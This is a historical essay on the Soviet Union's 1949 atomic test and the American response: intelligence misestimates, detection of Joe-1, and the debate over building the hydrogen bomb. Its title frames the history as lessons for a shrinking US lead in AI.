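# The loss of the US atomic monopoly in 1949, the American response, and its lessons for a narrowing AI lead

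## The American atomic monopoly and how it ended

The United States was the only country with atomic weapons from July 1945, when it tested the first atomic bomb in New Mexico, until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union exploded a plutonium bomb at Semipalatinsk in north-eastern Kazakhstan. American intelligence named the Soviet test Joe-1, after Joseph Stalin. Stalin's government kept quiet about it, and President Harry Truman announced it on 23 September. Within a year Truman had ordered work on a hydrogen bomb, his officials had drafted a plan for large-scale rearmament, and a member of his own administration had publicly called for preventive war, a war started now because the attacker expects the balance of power to worsen later. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now cite the episode when they ask what might happen if the American lead over China in AI shrinks.

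### Two kinds of bomb, and who was in charge of them

The bombs of 1945 worked by fission. When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium-239, the nucleus splits into two lighter ones and releases energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split further nuclei in a chain reaction. In a bomb, high explosives force enough of this material together for the chain reaction to grow rapidly. Uranium-235 makes up less than one per cent of natural uranium, and engineers have to separate it from the rest. Plutonium forms in nuclear reactors when uranium absorbs neutrons. Both methods require a lot of uranium, which is why American analysts paid close attention to Soviet mines.

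A fusion bomb, or hydrogen bomb, gets most of its energy from the opposite process, in which nuclei of heavy forms of hydrogen join. This happens only at many millions of degrees, and the only practical source of such heat was a fission bomb. In 1949 nobody knew how to use a fission bomb to set off a fusion bomb, or whether it could be done. Officials called the proposed weapon the Super. According to *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, they thought it might be 1,000 or more times as powerful as the bombs that had ended the war.

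The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 had transferred the atomic program from the Army to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). According to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010), the Act's principal author was Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut. The AEC's five commissioners, chaired by David Lilienthal, ran the laboratories and factories and kept custody of the finished bombs. A General Advisory Committee (GAC) of scientists advised them, led by Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. In Congress, the AEC answered to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had members from both houses and which McMahon chaired in 1949.

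The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, decided how many bombs they wanted. The National Security Council (NSC) brought together the president's diplomatic and military advisers, and Truman had appointed a special NSC committee on atomic questions, made up of Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson. Relations among their three departments were poor. *Atomic Shield*, the AEC's official history by Hewlett and Duncan, describes how Johnson refused to let the AEC, as the "producer" of bombs, discuss how many the military, as the "consumer", really needed.

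### What the monopoly consisted of

The United States had few atomic bombs for most of its monopoly. In April 1947 the stockpile probably held the parts for seven bombs, none of them fully assembled. By January 1949 it had reached 56, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Gartner's table *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, in a standard statistical reference work, gives higher figures: 6 bombs for 1945, 11 for 1946, 32 for 1947, 110 for 1948 and 235 for 1949. The 110 for 1948 is hard to reconcile with 56 at the start of 1949, so the series is best read as an upper limit. In both sources, most of the growth came in the last year or two before Joe-1.

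Aircraft were scarce too. An early atomic bomb weighed about four tons, and only B-29 bombers with rebuilt bomb bays could carry one. The Air Force had 46 of these at the end of the war and 23 in working order at the end of 1946. *Atomic Cowboys* (2026), a West Point study, counts 22 in 1947. By January 1949 there were more than 120 suitable aircraft and six teams trained to assemble the bombs, according to the history website Weapons and Warfare, a weaker source.

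Very few people knew any of this. McMahon complained in a 1949 speech that only the commissioners, senior officers and a few others knew whether the country had five bombs or five hundred. He was not one of them, even though he chaired the committee that oversaw the program.

Washington still relied on these weapons, chiefly because it had so little else. The United States had brought most of its forces home after 1945, while the Soviet army stayed in eastern Germany and much of Eastern Europe in numbers that no Western government was prepared to match. According to *Atomic Cowboys*, the planned US military budget for 1946 was cut from $70 billion to $49 billion, with $15 billion intended for the following year. An atomic air force was a cheap way to offset the Soviet advantage in troops. It could threaten the Soviet Union itself, even though it could not stop Soviet divisions at a border.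 The 1949 war plan called for bombers to strike industry in and around some seventy Soviet cities.

When McMahon wrote to Johnson in July 1949, he assumed that strategic bombing with atomic weapons had become the nation's first line of defense. His staff director, William Borden, estimated that these weapons had taken no more than one-thirtieth of the military budget since the war. The United States could rely on this inexpensive defense as long as the Soviet Union could not retaliate with atomic weapons, so the date of the first Soviet bomb mattered a great deal.

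### What the analysts expected

The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and its Office of Reports and Estimates were responsible for predicting that date. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) finds that the office's estimates grew more precise and less accurate over three years. In October 1946 the analysts expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. In December 1947 they doubted that one could come before 1953. In the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), the agency's director, Admiral Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Truman that mid-1950 was "remotely possible" and mid-1953 the most probable date. The intelligence staffs of the State Department, the Army, the Air Force and the AEC agreed.

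According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Army guessed 1960 for the first Soviet atomic bomb, the Navy 1965 and the Air Force 1952.

An interagency committee reviewed the question again in July 1949 and kept both dates. A covering note from the State Department described this as the first estimate in which reliable intelligence backed up what had been educated guesses. The new evidence concerned heavy water, which, like graphite, can slow the neutrons in a plutonium-producing reactor. Analysts had proof of a large Soviet heavy-water program but not even a low-grade rumor of suitable graphite. If the Soviets were relying on heavy water alone, they could not have enough plutonium before mid-1951. The note added that nobody could rule out a graphite reactor. The heavy-water evidence was sound, but the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* identifies a graphite reactor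 near Chelyabinsk, in the Urals, as the source of the plutonium in Joe-1.

Burr (2009), who edited the National Security Archive's collection of declassified records on Joe-1, found that a CIA paper of 20 September 1949 still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union had tested one three weeks before the paper, and Truman announced the test three days after it.

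### Why they were wrong

Most of the error came from underestimating the Soviet uranium supply. Britain and the United States had bought up the rich ores outside the Soviet Union, and prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviets had little of their own. Analysts treated the surveys as hard data. They then estimated how far the Soviets had got on the timetable of the American wartime project and counted forward. Steury points out that the analysts left out several Soviet advantages: the Soviets could read what the Americans had published after the war, they had captured German scientists, they had spies, and they knew for certain that a bomb would work, which nobody at Los Alamos had known.

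Evidence from Germany should have undermined the uranium figure. In December 1946 a chemical engineer from a works at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone, reported that the plant had begun making metallic calcium for shipment east. Very pure calcium can be used to turn uranium compounds into metal for reactors. By January 1947 the order stood at 30 tons a month, distilled for purity, while American firms made three to five tons a year for non-atomic purposes. That summer a source inside the works supplied documents for three rail cars of calcium bound for Elektrostal, near Moscow, where a team of German uranium specialists was working. The American government's metallurgist tested samples and found the calcium good enough for American reactors. Lowenhaupt, one of the analysts involved, recalls the hunt in *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium*.

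Steury reports that this much calcium could yield as much as 60 tons of uranium metal a month, far more than the known Soviet ore could supply. Burr writes that the CIA's estimators failed to consider the calcium evidence, but in the summary report of June 1947 they did draw the right inference, that the Soviets appeared to be building two large plutonium reactors. They then set it aside because the estimated ore reserves could not feed the reactors. Lowenhaupt calls their trust in the ore estimate "hubris". The same report gave January 1950 as the earliest conceivable date for a bomb, which was only four months after the first Soviet test and closer than any later estimate. When the CIA raised its estimate of Soviet uranium in 1948, it increased the number of bombs it expected by 1955 but did not change the expected date of the first one.

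Inattention also contributed. Steury finds that none of the about 80 estimates the office wrote between 1946 and 1949 was devoted to the Soviet atomic program. Its analysts were busy with Berlin, the Italian elections and whether Stalin meant to attack the West. They thought he did not, and later research supports that view.

American officials also did not know how much the Soviets had learned through espionage. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had fled to Britain, worked at Los Alamos from 1944 to 1946 and passed Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. British police did not arrest him until February 1950. According to Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb*, Joe-1 was nearly a copy of the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. In July 1950, five months after the arrest, the CIA still held that the Soviets had gained nothing from penetrating the wartime project.

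Fuchs and the other spies explain only part of the surprise. Burr estimates that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two. Without it, the test would have come in 1950 or 1951, still about two years or more before the date the CIA thought most likely.

### Finding the evidence

The United States nearly had no way to detect the test. In April 1947 Lewis Strauss, a banker newly appointed to the AEC, asked what the armed forces were doing to detect a foreign explosion and learned they were doing nothing. The Army gave the task to its air arm that September. American tests at Eniwetok, in the Pacific, showed in 1948 that aircraft could collect bomb debris at long range, which Oppenheimer had doubted. By the spring of 1949 weather planes fitted with paper filters were flying regular routes from Alaska to Japan and to the North Pole.

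On 3 September one of these planes, a WB-29 flying from Japan to Alaska, exposed a filter paper for three hours at 18,000 feet, east of the Kamchatka Peninsula. When tested on the ground, the paper gave 85 radioactive counts a minute. The threshold for an alert was 50, according to Northrup and Rock, who wrote up the case for the CIA's internal journal. Until 1 August the threshold had been 100, which the first filter would not have reached, though a second from the same aircraft measured 153. This was Alert 112, and the previous 111 had all turned out to have natural causes.

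The Air Force sent up more planes. By 16 September, 92 special flights had collected more than 500 radioactive samples, from Guam to the North Pole and from California to the British Isles. Laboratory analysis had found fission products in the first samples by the early hours of 7 September. This proved that fission had occurred, but not that a bomb had caused it, since a reactor accident would also release such material. On 9 September, Hillenkoetter gave Truman four possible causes in a CIA memorandum, *Report of Surveilance* (1949): an atomic explosion in Asia, a volcano, gases from the American plutonium plant at Hanford, or waste or an explosion at a Soviet atomic plant. A volcano north of Japan had been active on 2 September.

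Chemical analysis showed that the debris came from a bomb. Tracerlab, a young private company under contract to the Air Force, dissolved the filters at its laboratory in Berkeley, California, and separated out isotopes of barium, cerium, molybdenum, zirconium and other elements. Each isotope decays at a fixed rate, so the chemists could calculate from the remaining quantities when each had formed. A reactor produces fission products over weeks or months, so its debris varies in age, whereas a bomb produces them all at once. Tracerlab's isotopes had all formed at the same time, which the company put at midnight Greenwich time on 29 August, about an hour from the actual time. The mixture of plutonium and ordinary uranium in the debris also showed that the bomb had a plutonium core inside a uranium shell.

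Meanwhile, the radioactive air was drifting out over the Atlantic. Late on Friday 9 September, the Air Force asked Carroll Wilson, the AEC's general manager, whether it could warn the British. Sharing atomic information with a foreign government might break the Atomic Energy Act, but waiting a day might mean losing the samples. At six o'clock Wilson telephoned the British representative in Washington, who spent most of the night at a Pentagon teletype. According to Burr, the next routine British sampling flight was not due until 14 September, but British aircraft went up early and found more traces.

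The Navy used a different detection method. Its research laboratory collected rainwater from clean aluminum roofs in Washington and at Kodiak, Alaska, and added a chemical that carried suspended particles to the bottom of the tank. Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford, who helped build the system, describe it in *Detecting the Soviet Bomb*. The Kodiak rain gave tens of thousands of counts a minute, compared with a few dozen from the first aircraft filter, and indicated that the explosion had occurred no earlier than 24 August. An independent method was useful because contamination that some B-29s picked up at Eniwetok had earlier caused false alarms.

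### The doubters and the announcement

By 14 September about 95 per cent of the experts who had seen the data believed that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. Louis Johnson sided with the other 5 per cent. To prevent this kind of dispute, officials had asked Vannevar Bush, who had run American military research during the war, to chair a panel of outside experts. Bush, Oppenheimer, the physicist Robert Bacher and Admiral William Parsons spent 19 September questioning the scientists, with a British delegation present. They found the evidence "consistent with" an atomic bomb explosion and saw no likely alternative.

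In the same week, an order came to stop further spending on long-range detection. A review panel set up in the spring had recommended cuts, and its recommendation had moved up through the Defense Department while the samples were coming in. Northrup and Rock describe how the detection staff got the order revoked.

Lilienthal, who wanted an immediate announcement, flew back from his holiday and saw Truman on 20 September. Truman was not yet sure that the Russians had the bomb. He also had other reasons to wait, because Britain had just devalued the pound, strikes were threatened at home, and the United Nations General Assembly was in session. The AEC's side replied that some 300 people already knew and that a leak was certain. Accounts differ on what decided the timing. According to Northrup and Rock, officials at the White House were discussing a few more days' delay on 23 September when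 they learned by telephone that a rumor was about to break. According to Hewlett and Duncan, Truman had told McMahon on 22 September that he would announce the test at the next day's Cabinet meeting. On their account, Truman had already chosen the day, though the rumor may have determined the hour.

Truman (1949), in *Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test*, spoke of an atomic "explosion" rather than a bomb, perhaps because he still had doubts. He reminded Americans that their government had always expected other nations to catch up, and he again called for international control of atomic energy. The press took the news calmly, but the Joint Committee was alarmed when officials briefed it that morning. When a clap of thunder interrupted the briefing, somebody cried out, "My God, that must be Number Two!" Some members talked vaguely of military reprisals.

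Joe-1 gave supporters of expanded bomb production a better argument, but the proposal was already in draft when the first filter came back. The AEC discussed it on 14 September, before the Bush panel had met.

### "I don't think we were taken by surprise"

Hillenkoetter told the Joint Committee in closed session on 17 October that the CIA had been wrong by only "a few months" and denied that it had been taken by surprise. McMahon then read out the committee estimate that gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. Senator Eugene Millikin of Colorado called it a "very bad mis-estimate". Representative Chet Holifield defended the director, saying that nobody can order intelligence out of Russia like groceries.

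Hillenkoetter's "few months" makes sense only if counted from mid-1950, the date his agency had called remotely possible. The error was about ten months measured from that date, but nearly four years measured from mid-1953. The CIA's revised memorandum of 25 October, *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR* (1949), also compared the explosion with the mid-1950 date and omitted mid-1953.

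Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado asked how the Soviets could have found the best way to build a bomb without some help. Hillenkoetter credited the quality of Soviet science. The committee did not learn until February 1950 that Klaus Fuchs had given the Soviets information about the bomb.

### Timeline to the end of 1950

- **16 July 1945:** The United States tests the first atomic bomb.
- **29 August 1949:** The Soviet Union tests Joe-1.
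- **3 September 1949:** A weather plane's filter sets off Alert 112.
- **23 September 1949:** Truman announces the Soviet explosion.
- **1 October 1949:** Mao Zedong proclaims the People's Republic of China.
- **5 October 1949:** Strauss urges his fellow commissioners to pursue the Super.
- **30 October 1949:** The GAC advises against developing it. Three of the five commissioners later take the same side.
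- **31 January 1950:** Truman directs the AEC to continue work on all atomic weapons, the hydrogen bomb included.
- **2 February 1950:** British police arrest Fuchs.
- **14 April 1950:** Date of NSC-68, the report in which officials call for a rapid military, political and economic build-up.
- **25 June 1950:** North Korea invades South Korea.
- **25 August 1950:** Navy Secretary Francis Matthews calls for preventive war in a speech in Boston.
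- **30 September 1950:** Truman approves the conclusions of NSC-68 as policy.
- **16 December 1950:** Truman declares a national emergency, after Chinese armies have driven back American and allied forces in Korea.

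## The case against a crash hydrogen bomb program

The AEC asked its scientific advisers about the Super, and the General Advisory Committee (1949) met in Washington on 29 and 30 October. Eight of its nine members attended, all of whom had led wartime weapons projects. They heard from General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, George Kennan, the State Department's best-known expert on Russia, and the physicists Hans Bethe and Robert Serber. None of the eight endorsed a crash program. They began their report, which is the fullest statement of the case against such a program, by asking for more atomic weapons.

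### More fission bombs

The committee told Lilienthal that it was not satisfied with the current production of bomb material. It wanted urgent studies of low-grade ores, new separation plants and new reactors, and it asked the AEC not to dismiss projects merely because they were expensive. It also wanted more work on tactical atomic weapons, for use against armies in the field.

The committee also recommended building new reactors to supply neutrons for making materials such as plutonium, uranium-233 (another possible bomb fuel) and tritium, the heaviest form of hydrogen. Tritium could be used in the Super or in a booster, a fission bomb in which a small amount of hydrogen fuel burns and releases neutrons that make the fission more efficient. The AEC already planned to test a booster in 1951, and the committee strongly favored it. The majority added that the AEC and its contractors should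 understand that the new reactors were not a step toward the Super.

In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, the physicist Herbert York takes these passages as proof that the committee objected to a single application of fusion and did not oppose atomic weapons or fusion research in general. That seems right about what the members intended, but the technical distinction was hard to maintain. In a 1944 letter quoted in *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein 1989), Oppenheimer described the booster as a practical transition from the fission bomb to the Super. York himself thinks booster work would eventually have led to the ideas behind very large bombs. The committee's program would therefore have kept the United States fairly close to the weapon it was renouncing. Staying close was a sensible precaution, but it would also have given Stalin's government a reason to doubt the renunciation.

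### What building a Super would take

The second part of the report dealt with the technology. The main fuel was to be deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and physicists at Los Alamos had worried since 1944 that it would lose heat too quickly to ignite. They proposed adding tritium, which ignites more easily and could then set off the deuterium, but tritium was extremely difficult to produce. The committee wrote that the program still had to make enough tritium, reduce the very large uncertainties in the theory, engineer a promising design, and test whether the mixture would ignite.

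Only a full explosion, not theory, could show whether a design worked, and it might take many explosions to establish that no design would. The committee nevertheless judged that an "imaginative and concerted attack" had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. The AEC's commissioners also put the odds at better than even and thought three years the probable minimum. The first American test of a true superbomb, code-named Mike, was on 1 November 1952, almost exactly three years after these estimates.

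York uses this forecast to answer a later charge by Oppenheimer's critics that the committee had exaggerated the technical difficulties to support a moral objection. The charge does not fit the main report. It fits slightly better with the annex that six members signed the same day, in which they wrote that it was "by no means certain" that anyone could develop the weapon at all. A 60 per cent chance would be consistent with both the forecast and the annex, but someone who read only the annex would get a more pessimistic impression.

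A government could not find out whether the Super was possible before deciding whether to have one, because the only way to find out was to build one and set it off. The committee wanted the public to know this.

If ignition worked, the explosion had no upper limit, because engineers could keep adding deuterium, which was cheap. A bomb small enough for an aircraft might have hundreds of times the effect of existing bombs, and one carried by ship could be larger still. The committee could not tell whether the Super would destroy more area per dollar than fission bombs, and it saw no chance that smaller versions would be economical. This doubt about cost did not last, and York, writing in 1975, calls bombs of the Super type comparatively inexpensive. The committee objected mainly to the size of the explosion. Nobody could confine its effects to military targets, so using the bomb would kill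 far more civilians than atomic bombing already did.

### An unconditional renunciation or a mutual pledge

All eight members agreed that it would be wrong "at the present moment" to commit the country to an all-out effort. They asked the government to declassify enough about the Super to explain this in public. They disagreed about how binding the refusal should be and set out their reasons in two annexes.

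James Conant, the president of Harvard, wrote the majority annex, and Oppenheimer, Oliver Buckley, Lee DuBridge, Hartley Rowe and Cyril Smith also signed it. They wanted an unqualified commitment not to build the Super. In their view, the danger to mankind wholly outweighed any military advantage, and a weapon of unlimited power might become a weapon of genocide. They were alarmed by the radioactivity that even a few Supers might spread around the world. The AEC's commissioners thought about ten might dangerously pollute the atmosphere. The six signers also expected that owning the weapon would turn world opinion against the United States.

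They wrote that a super bomb "should never be produced". At the 1954 hearing on Oppenheimer's security clearance, excerpted in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, lawyers examined how literally to take this. Oppenheimer testified that the committee had told the AEC its opposition could not be permanent, but under further questioning he conceded that the annex opposed the program itself and not only a crash version of it. The annex supports both answers to some extent, because its next sentence adds a time limit, saying that mankind would be better off without a demonstration "until the present climate of world opinion changes".

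The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wrote the minority annex. Their language was harsher than Conant's, but their proposal was more flexible. They called the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and asked Truman to tell the world that it was wrong on ethical grounds to start developing it. At the same time, the United States would invite other nations to join a solemn pledge not to build such weapons. Even without inspections, a test by a country that broke the pledge could probably be detected from outside by physical means.

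Fermi and Rabi did not say what should happen if Moscow refused to renounce the Super. The AEC's commissioners told Truman that the two men would renounce it only if the Soviets also pledged to. York describes the link between American renunciation and a Soviet pledge as loose. Galison and Bernstein conclude that Fermi reluctantly accepted that America would have to build the Super if the Soviets did. The annex also refers, oddly, to having the means of military retaliation for the "production or use" of a Super. Retaliation for production would mean attacking a country for building a weapon, and Fermi and Rabi did not pursue the point.

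The agreement among the eight was less solid than it looked. The ninth member, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, was in Sweden. Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that Seaborg had not given his views before the meeting, and counsel then produced a letter Seaborg had sent him on 14 October. Several of those present had also changed their minds, some more than once. According to Galison and Bernstein, Oppenheimer and Fermi supported the Super during the war and turned against it on moral grounds in late 1945. Fermi was urging work on it again by early 1947, and Oppenheimer and Conant endorsed the AEC's efforts, with some doubts, until September 1949. One explanation is that the proposal itself changed that autumn, from slow theoretical study to an all-out effort. Critics could fairly reply that a weapon that was evil in any light had been just as evil in 1947. But when the members met again in early December,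 Oppenheimer reported that none wished to change the views they had given in October.

### Could fission bombs answer a Soviet Super?

Both annexes relied on the premise that if the Soviet Union built a Super and used it, the United States could reply with its atomic bombs. The majority thought this would be "comparably effective". If so, the United States could decline to build the Super on moral grounds without endangering itself.

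The majority's own estimates give some support to the premise. Its members expected a Super to release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as an existing bomb but to devastate only 20 to 100 times the area. The radius of blast damage grows roughly with the cube root of the energy, so the area grows with the two-thirds power. A thousand times the energy therefore gives about 100 times the area. A hundred ordinary bombs, well spread out, would devastate as large an area as the largest Super then under discussion, with a tenth of the energy.

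Even at the highest published figure for 1949, 235 bombs, the American stockpile could have destroyed little more area than two of the largest Supers. But the stockpile looks more adequate when compared with its targets. The American war plan of that year named about seventy cities, and over most of them a Super would have spent much of its force on the surrounding countryside. The AEC's five commissioners, two of whom opposed a simple renunciation, all accepted that Supers might not greatly increase the area the United States could destroy by 1956. One reason is that making tritium uses neutrons that could otherwise make plutonium.

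The argument still had serious gaps. Delivering a hundred bombs takes far more aircraft than delivering one. More important, the committee assumed that enough American bombs and bombers would survive to retaliate. It did not discuss surprise attack, although an official committee on postwar policy had warned in 1944 that hydrogen bombs might let an enemy decide a war in a single day before declaring it. The commissioners added that delivery by ship might make the United States more vulnerable to the Super than Russia was.

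Gordon Dean, one of the two commissioners who disagreed with Lilienthal, objected on political grounds. He thought that renouncing the Super would give the Soviet Union a potential monopoly and might shake Western Europe's confidence. He also thought Soviet leaders might put off an aggressive war if they knew that a single American weapon could obliterate Moscow. His argument did not depend on how many square miles the bomb could destroy, and the committee had no real answer beyond its belief that world opinion would favor restraint.

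York tested the premise in hindsight by supposing that Truman had taken the committee's advice and that the Soviet program had continued exactly as it did. Truman actually ordered the work to go ahead, and The New York Review of Books dates his secret order for an all-out effort to early March 1950. Without that effort, the United States would still have had King, a 500-kiloton fission bomb that it tested in November 1952 and that Bethe had first proposed as a substitute for the Super. The first Soviet explosion to involve fusion, in August 1953, was probably smaller than King, and the first true Soviet superbomb came in November 1955. York estimates that the United States, alarmed by the 1953 test, would have had its own superbomb between September 1955 and April 1956. A few months either way would have mattered little, since it usually takes years after a successful test to build a large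 number of usable weapons.

King would only have narrowed the gap, because by the same two-thirds rule, the 15-megaton bomb that the United States tested in 1954 would devastate about ten times as much ground as King. York's reconstruction still makes a strong case that the United States could have inflicted ruinous damage throughout the 1950s without the Super. But it depends on a Soviet timetable that nobody in Washington knew in 1949, and it does not address Dean's worry about the allies.

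### Restraint as an example

The majority also hoped that by declining to build the Super, the United States could provide "by example some limitations on the totality of war". This seems to conflict with another sentence in their annex, which denies that an American program would deter the Russians from having one. If Stalin would decide regardless of what the Americans built, it is hard to see why American restraint would influence him. The two claims can be reconciled if an American program would provoke a Soviet one without being able to deter it, or if the example was meant for the rest of the world, but the six did not say which they had in mind.

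Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, thought the hope was unrealistic. Gordon Arneson, who handled atomic questions at the State Department, recalled in WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that Acheson had listened to Oppenheimer for an hour and a half and could not follow his argument. "How can you expect a paranoid adversary to disarm by example?" Acheson asked. The quotation may not be exact, because Arneson was speaking in the 1980s and had himself recommended building the bomb. In *R. Gordon Arneson Oral History Interview* (Johnson, 1990), Arneson described Acheson as the most flexible of the four State Department officials who worked on the decision. Acheson had also listened to Conant and Lilienthal at length, and they did not persuade him either.

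He had recent grounds for doubt. In 1946 the United States had offered, in the Baruch Plan, to place all dangerous atomic facilities under an international authority. The Soviet government rejected the plan and would not open its territory to inspectors. Setting an example is of little use if nobody can see whether the other side is following it, and Fermi and Rabi had tried to solve this problem. A Super required a full test, and American aircraft had just picked up the debris of Joe-1, so a pledge might be enforceable without inspections on Soviet soil. The AEC's commissioners agreed that the United States should be able to detect the first Soviet test of a Super.

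Detecting a test could limit how long a violation stayed secret, but a test comes near the end of a program. By the time American aircraft collected the debris, a country that had broken its pledge would have done most of the work, and the United States would be starting late. The commissioners warned that keeping pace with a determined Soviet effort would require immediate, vigorous action. Whether Stalin would have held back at all is a separate question that has to be judged from the Soviet record.

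Acheson had looked for a middle course. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Policy Planning Staff, Department of State* (1949) record that on 3 November he suggested a pause of 18 to 24 months, "bilateral if possible, unilateral if necessary". During the pause, the two governments would negotiate on atomic bombs, conventional forces, Germany and Japan, one treaty at a time. Each side might station four observers in the other's country. If that proved too difficult, they could do without inspection, on the theory that the Soviets could not develop the weapon in two years.

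Those who were reluctant to start a crash program thus had quite different plans for what to do if Moscow did not cooperate:

| Who | Proposal | If Moscow did not cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| GAC majority | Renounce the Super in public, without conditions | Rely on atomic bombs for reprisals |
| Fermi and Rabi | Call it wrong and invite a worldwide pledge | Watch for a test and keep atomic bombs for retaliation |
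| Lilienthal | Decide against it "at this time" and announce the decision | Keep the atomic stockpile as the deterrent |
| Commissioner Henry Smyth | The same, with new talks on international control | Review the decision early |
| Commissioners Dean and Strauss | Approach Moscow in secret first | Build it, if the Defense Department agrees |
| Acheson, on 3 November | Pause for 18 to 24 months | Produce both the Super and atomic bombs |

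The temporary pause was probably the most defensible of these. It did not depend on Stalin following anyone's example, and it limited what the United States could lose to about two years of work. Smyth similarly argued that a decision to hold back is easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed. But the officials at the 3 November meeting assumed that the Soviets were already working on the Super, in which case even two years could be a serious loss. By January, Acheson had dropped the idea and favored going ahead.

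### What the Super would conceal

Lilienthal also had an objection that would have applied even if the Super worked perfectly and the Soviets never built one. In November 1949, he sent Truman the commissioners' joint memorandum with a personal statement attached (Lilienthal 1949, *Development of a “Super” Bomb*). He and two colleagues, Smyth and Sumner Pike, advised against the weapon. Lilienthal argued that Americans already overvalued atomic bombs, seeing them as a cheap and easy way to keep the peace and stop the spread of Communism. A program to build Supers, he wrote, would begin "another costly cycle of misconception and illusion".

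In a blunter version of the argument, which York quotes, Lilienthal said that the country was relying on an asset that was losing its value, and that a decision to build the Super would tend to hide that fact and make it harder to find another course. Once the Soviet Union could reply in kind, every threat to use atomic bombs would carry a risk to American cities, and that risk would grow with the Soviet stockpile, whatever the size of the American bombs. A more powerful weapon might make relying on bombs instead of armies look sound for a few more years, and so delay the expensive work of replacing that policy.

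Acheson accepted much of this. Arneson recalled that Lilienthal wanted the government to re-examine its aims in peace and war before deciding on the Super, and that Acheson liked the idea but thought there was no time to do it first. The review came after the decision and produced NSC-68. That sequence weakens Lilienthal's objection as a reason to refuse the Super, since a government can both build a new bomb and strengthen its armies. It does not refute his diagnosis, which the officials who overruled him largely shared.

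Kennan went further than Lilienthal. At the 3 November meeting he warned that American policy as a whole risked becoming tied to the atomic bomb, because the Soviets were so far ahead in conventional arms and the bomb was so attractive to military planners. He compared building the Super without offering Moscow a way out to pushing the Russians against a closed door and demanding that they go through it. He saw a settlement over Germany as the way out.

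Kennan developed his views in a memorandum on the international control of atomic energy, completed on 20 January 1950. Hickerson (1950), in *Memorandum by the Assistant Secretary of State for United Nations Affairs (Hickerson)*, criticized a draft of it in detail. The draft treated the atomic bomb as morally different from other weapons and proposed a temporary ban, based on a formula that two American scientists had published in 1947. Hickerson thought the only way to prevent atomic war was to prevent war between countries that had the bomb. He argued that a ban would depend in considerable part on Soviet good faith, and he expected Moscow to find the necessary inspections no more acceptable than those under the Baruch Plan. He also opposed giving up the chief American offensive weapon unless the Soviet Union made matching cuts in its striking power.

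Hickerson assumed that the United States could keep a wide superiority in atomic weapons, perhaps indefinitely. Lilienthal could have accepted that and still disagreed, because he thought the weapons were losing value even while the United States held more of them. Hickerson recognized that the question was open, and he asked the Joint Chiefs what a substantial Soviet stockpile would mean for American strategy. He wanted policy to stay the same until they answered.

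Kennan also came to reject first use, the policy of being ready to use atomic weapons before an enemy does. Decades later, he argued in *The Illusion of Nuclear Security* that the United States had failed to help eliminate weapons of mass destruction because it refused to consider a ban on first use. In January 1950 he was less isolated on this issue than on the Super. According to *America's Cold Warrior*, Paul Nitze, who succeeded Kennan as head of the Policy Planning Staff and favored building the Super, sent Acheson a memorandum on 17 January about the consequences of pursuing it. Nitze wanted the study to start from a presumption in favor of using atomic weapons only in retaliation.

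In April, the National Security Council's *NSC 68* identified two difficulties with that policy. The United States and its allies would have to develop their non-atomic forces fully if they were to hold the bomb in reserve and still achieve their aims in a war. Even then, they could not be sure that the Soviet Union would never use its own atomic weapons. Acheson and his staff had already agreed in November that any major war would become atomic within about two and a half years, whatever ban or control system existed beforehand.

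Acheson eventually lost patience and, as Arneson recalled, told Kennan that if he persisted he should leave the foreign service, put on a monk's habit and stand on a street corner with a tin cup, announcing the end of the world. Kennan's position still had to face the first difficulty in NSC-68, which was that a country giving up first use would need far larger conventional forces to make up for it. Truman's administration had been holding the whole defense budget to about $13 billion.

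## The case for a crash hydrogen bomb program

Supporters of the Super agreed with Lilienthal that American atomic bombs were worth less now that the Soviet Union had one too, but they wanted to make up the loss with a bigger bomb. On 30 September 1949, a week after Truman announced Joe-1, Lewis Strauss drafted a memorandum to his fellow AEC commissioners. He argued that the United States had lost its absolute superiority in atomic weapons and kept only a relative advantage that would surely shrink. He thought it could regain absolute superiority only by a "quantum jump" in technology, such as the Super promised.

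Strauss doubted that he could win a vote in the AEC. According to Hewlett and Duncan, he sent Lilienthal the memorandum on 5 October and had lunch the same day with Admiral Sidney Souers, the executive secretary of the National Security Council. Souers found that Truman seemed to know nothing about the Super. Truman was interested at once and wanted Strauss to get the question to the White House quickly.

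### Berkeley, Los Alamos and Congress

Scientists in California had reached the same view separately. On 6 October Wendell Latimer, the dean of chemistry at Berkeley, warned Ernest Lawrence, who ran the university's Radiation Laboratory, that the Soviets might try to overtake the United States by going straight to a hydrogen bomb. Lawrence and the physicist Luis Alvarez flew to Los Alamos, where they found that the theorists could not work much faster because their main calculations had to wait for computers that were still being built. The first experiment was planned for 1951.

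Edward Teller, a Hungarian-born physicist who had worked on the Super since 1942, told them that the weapon would probably need a lot of tritium, so in the meantime they should press the AEC to start building a heavy-water reactor to make it. They were in Washington the next day, and on the Monday they had lunch with McMahon. Lawrence then asked General Kenneth Nichols, who ran the armed forces' atomic weapons project, to help get the Joint Chiefs to state a requirement for the Super, so the request for the weapon came from scientists before it came from the military.

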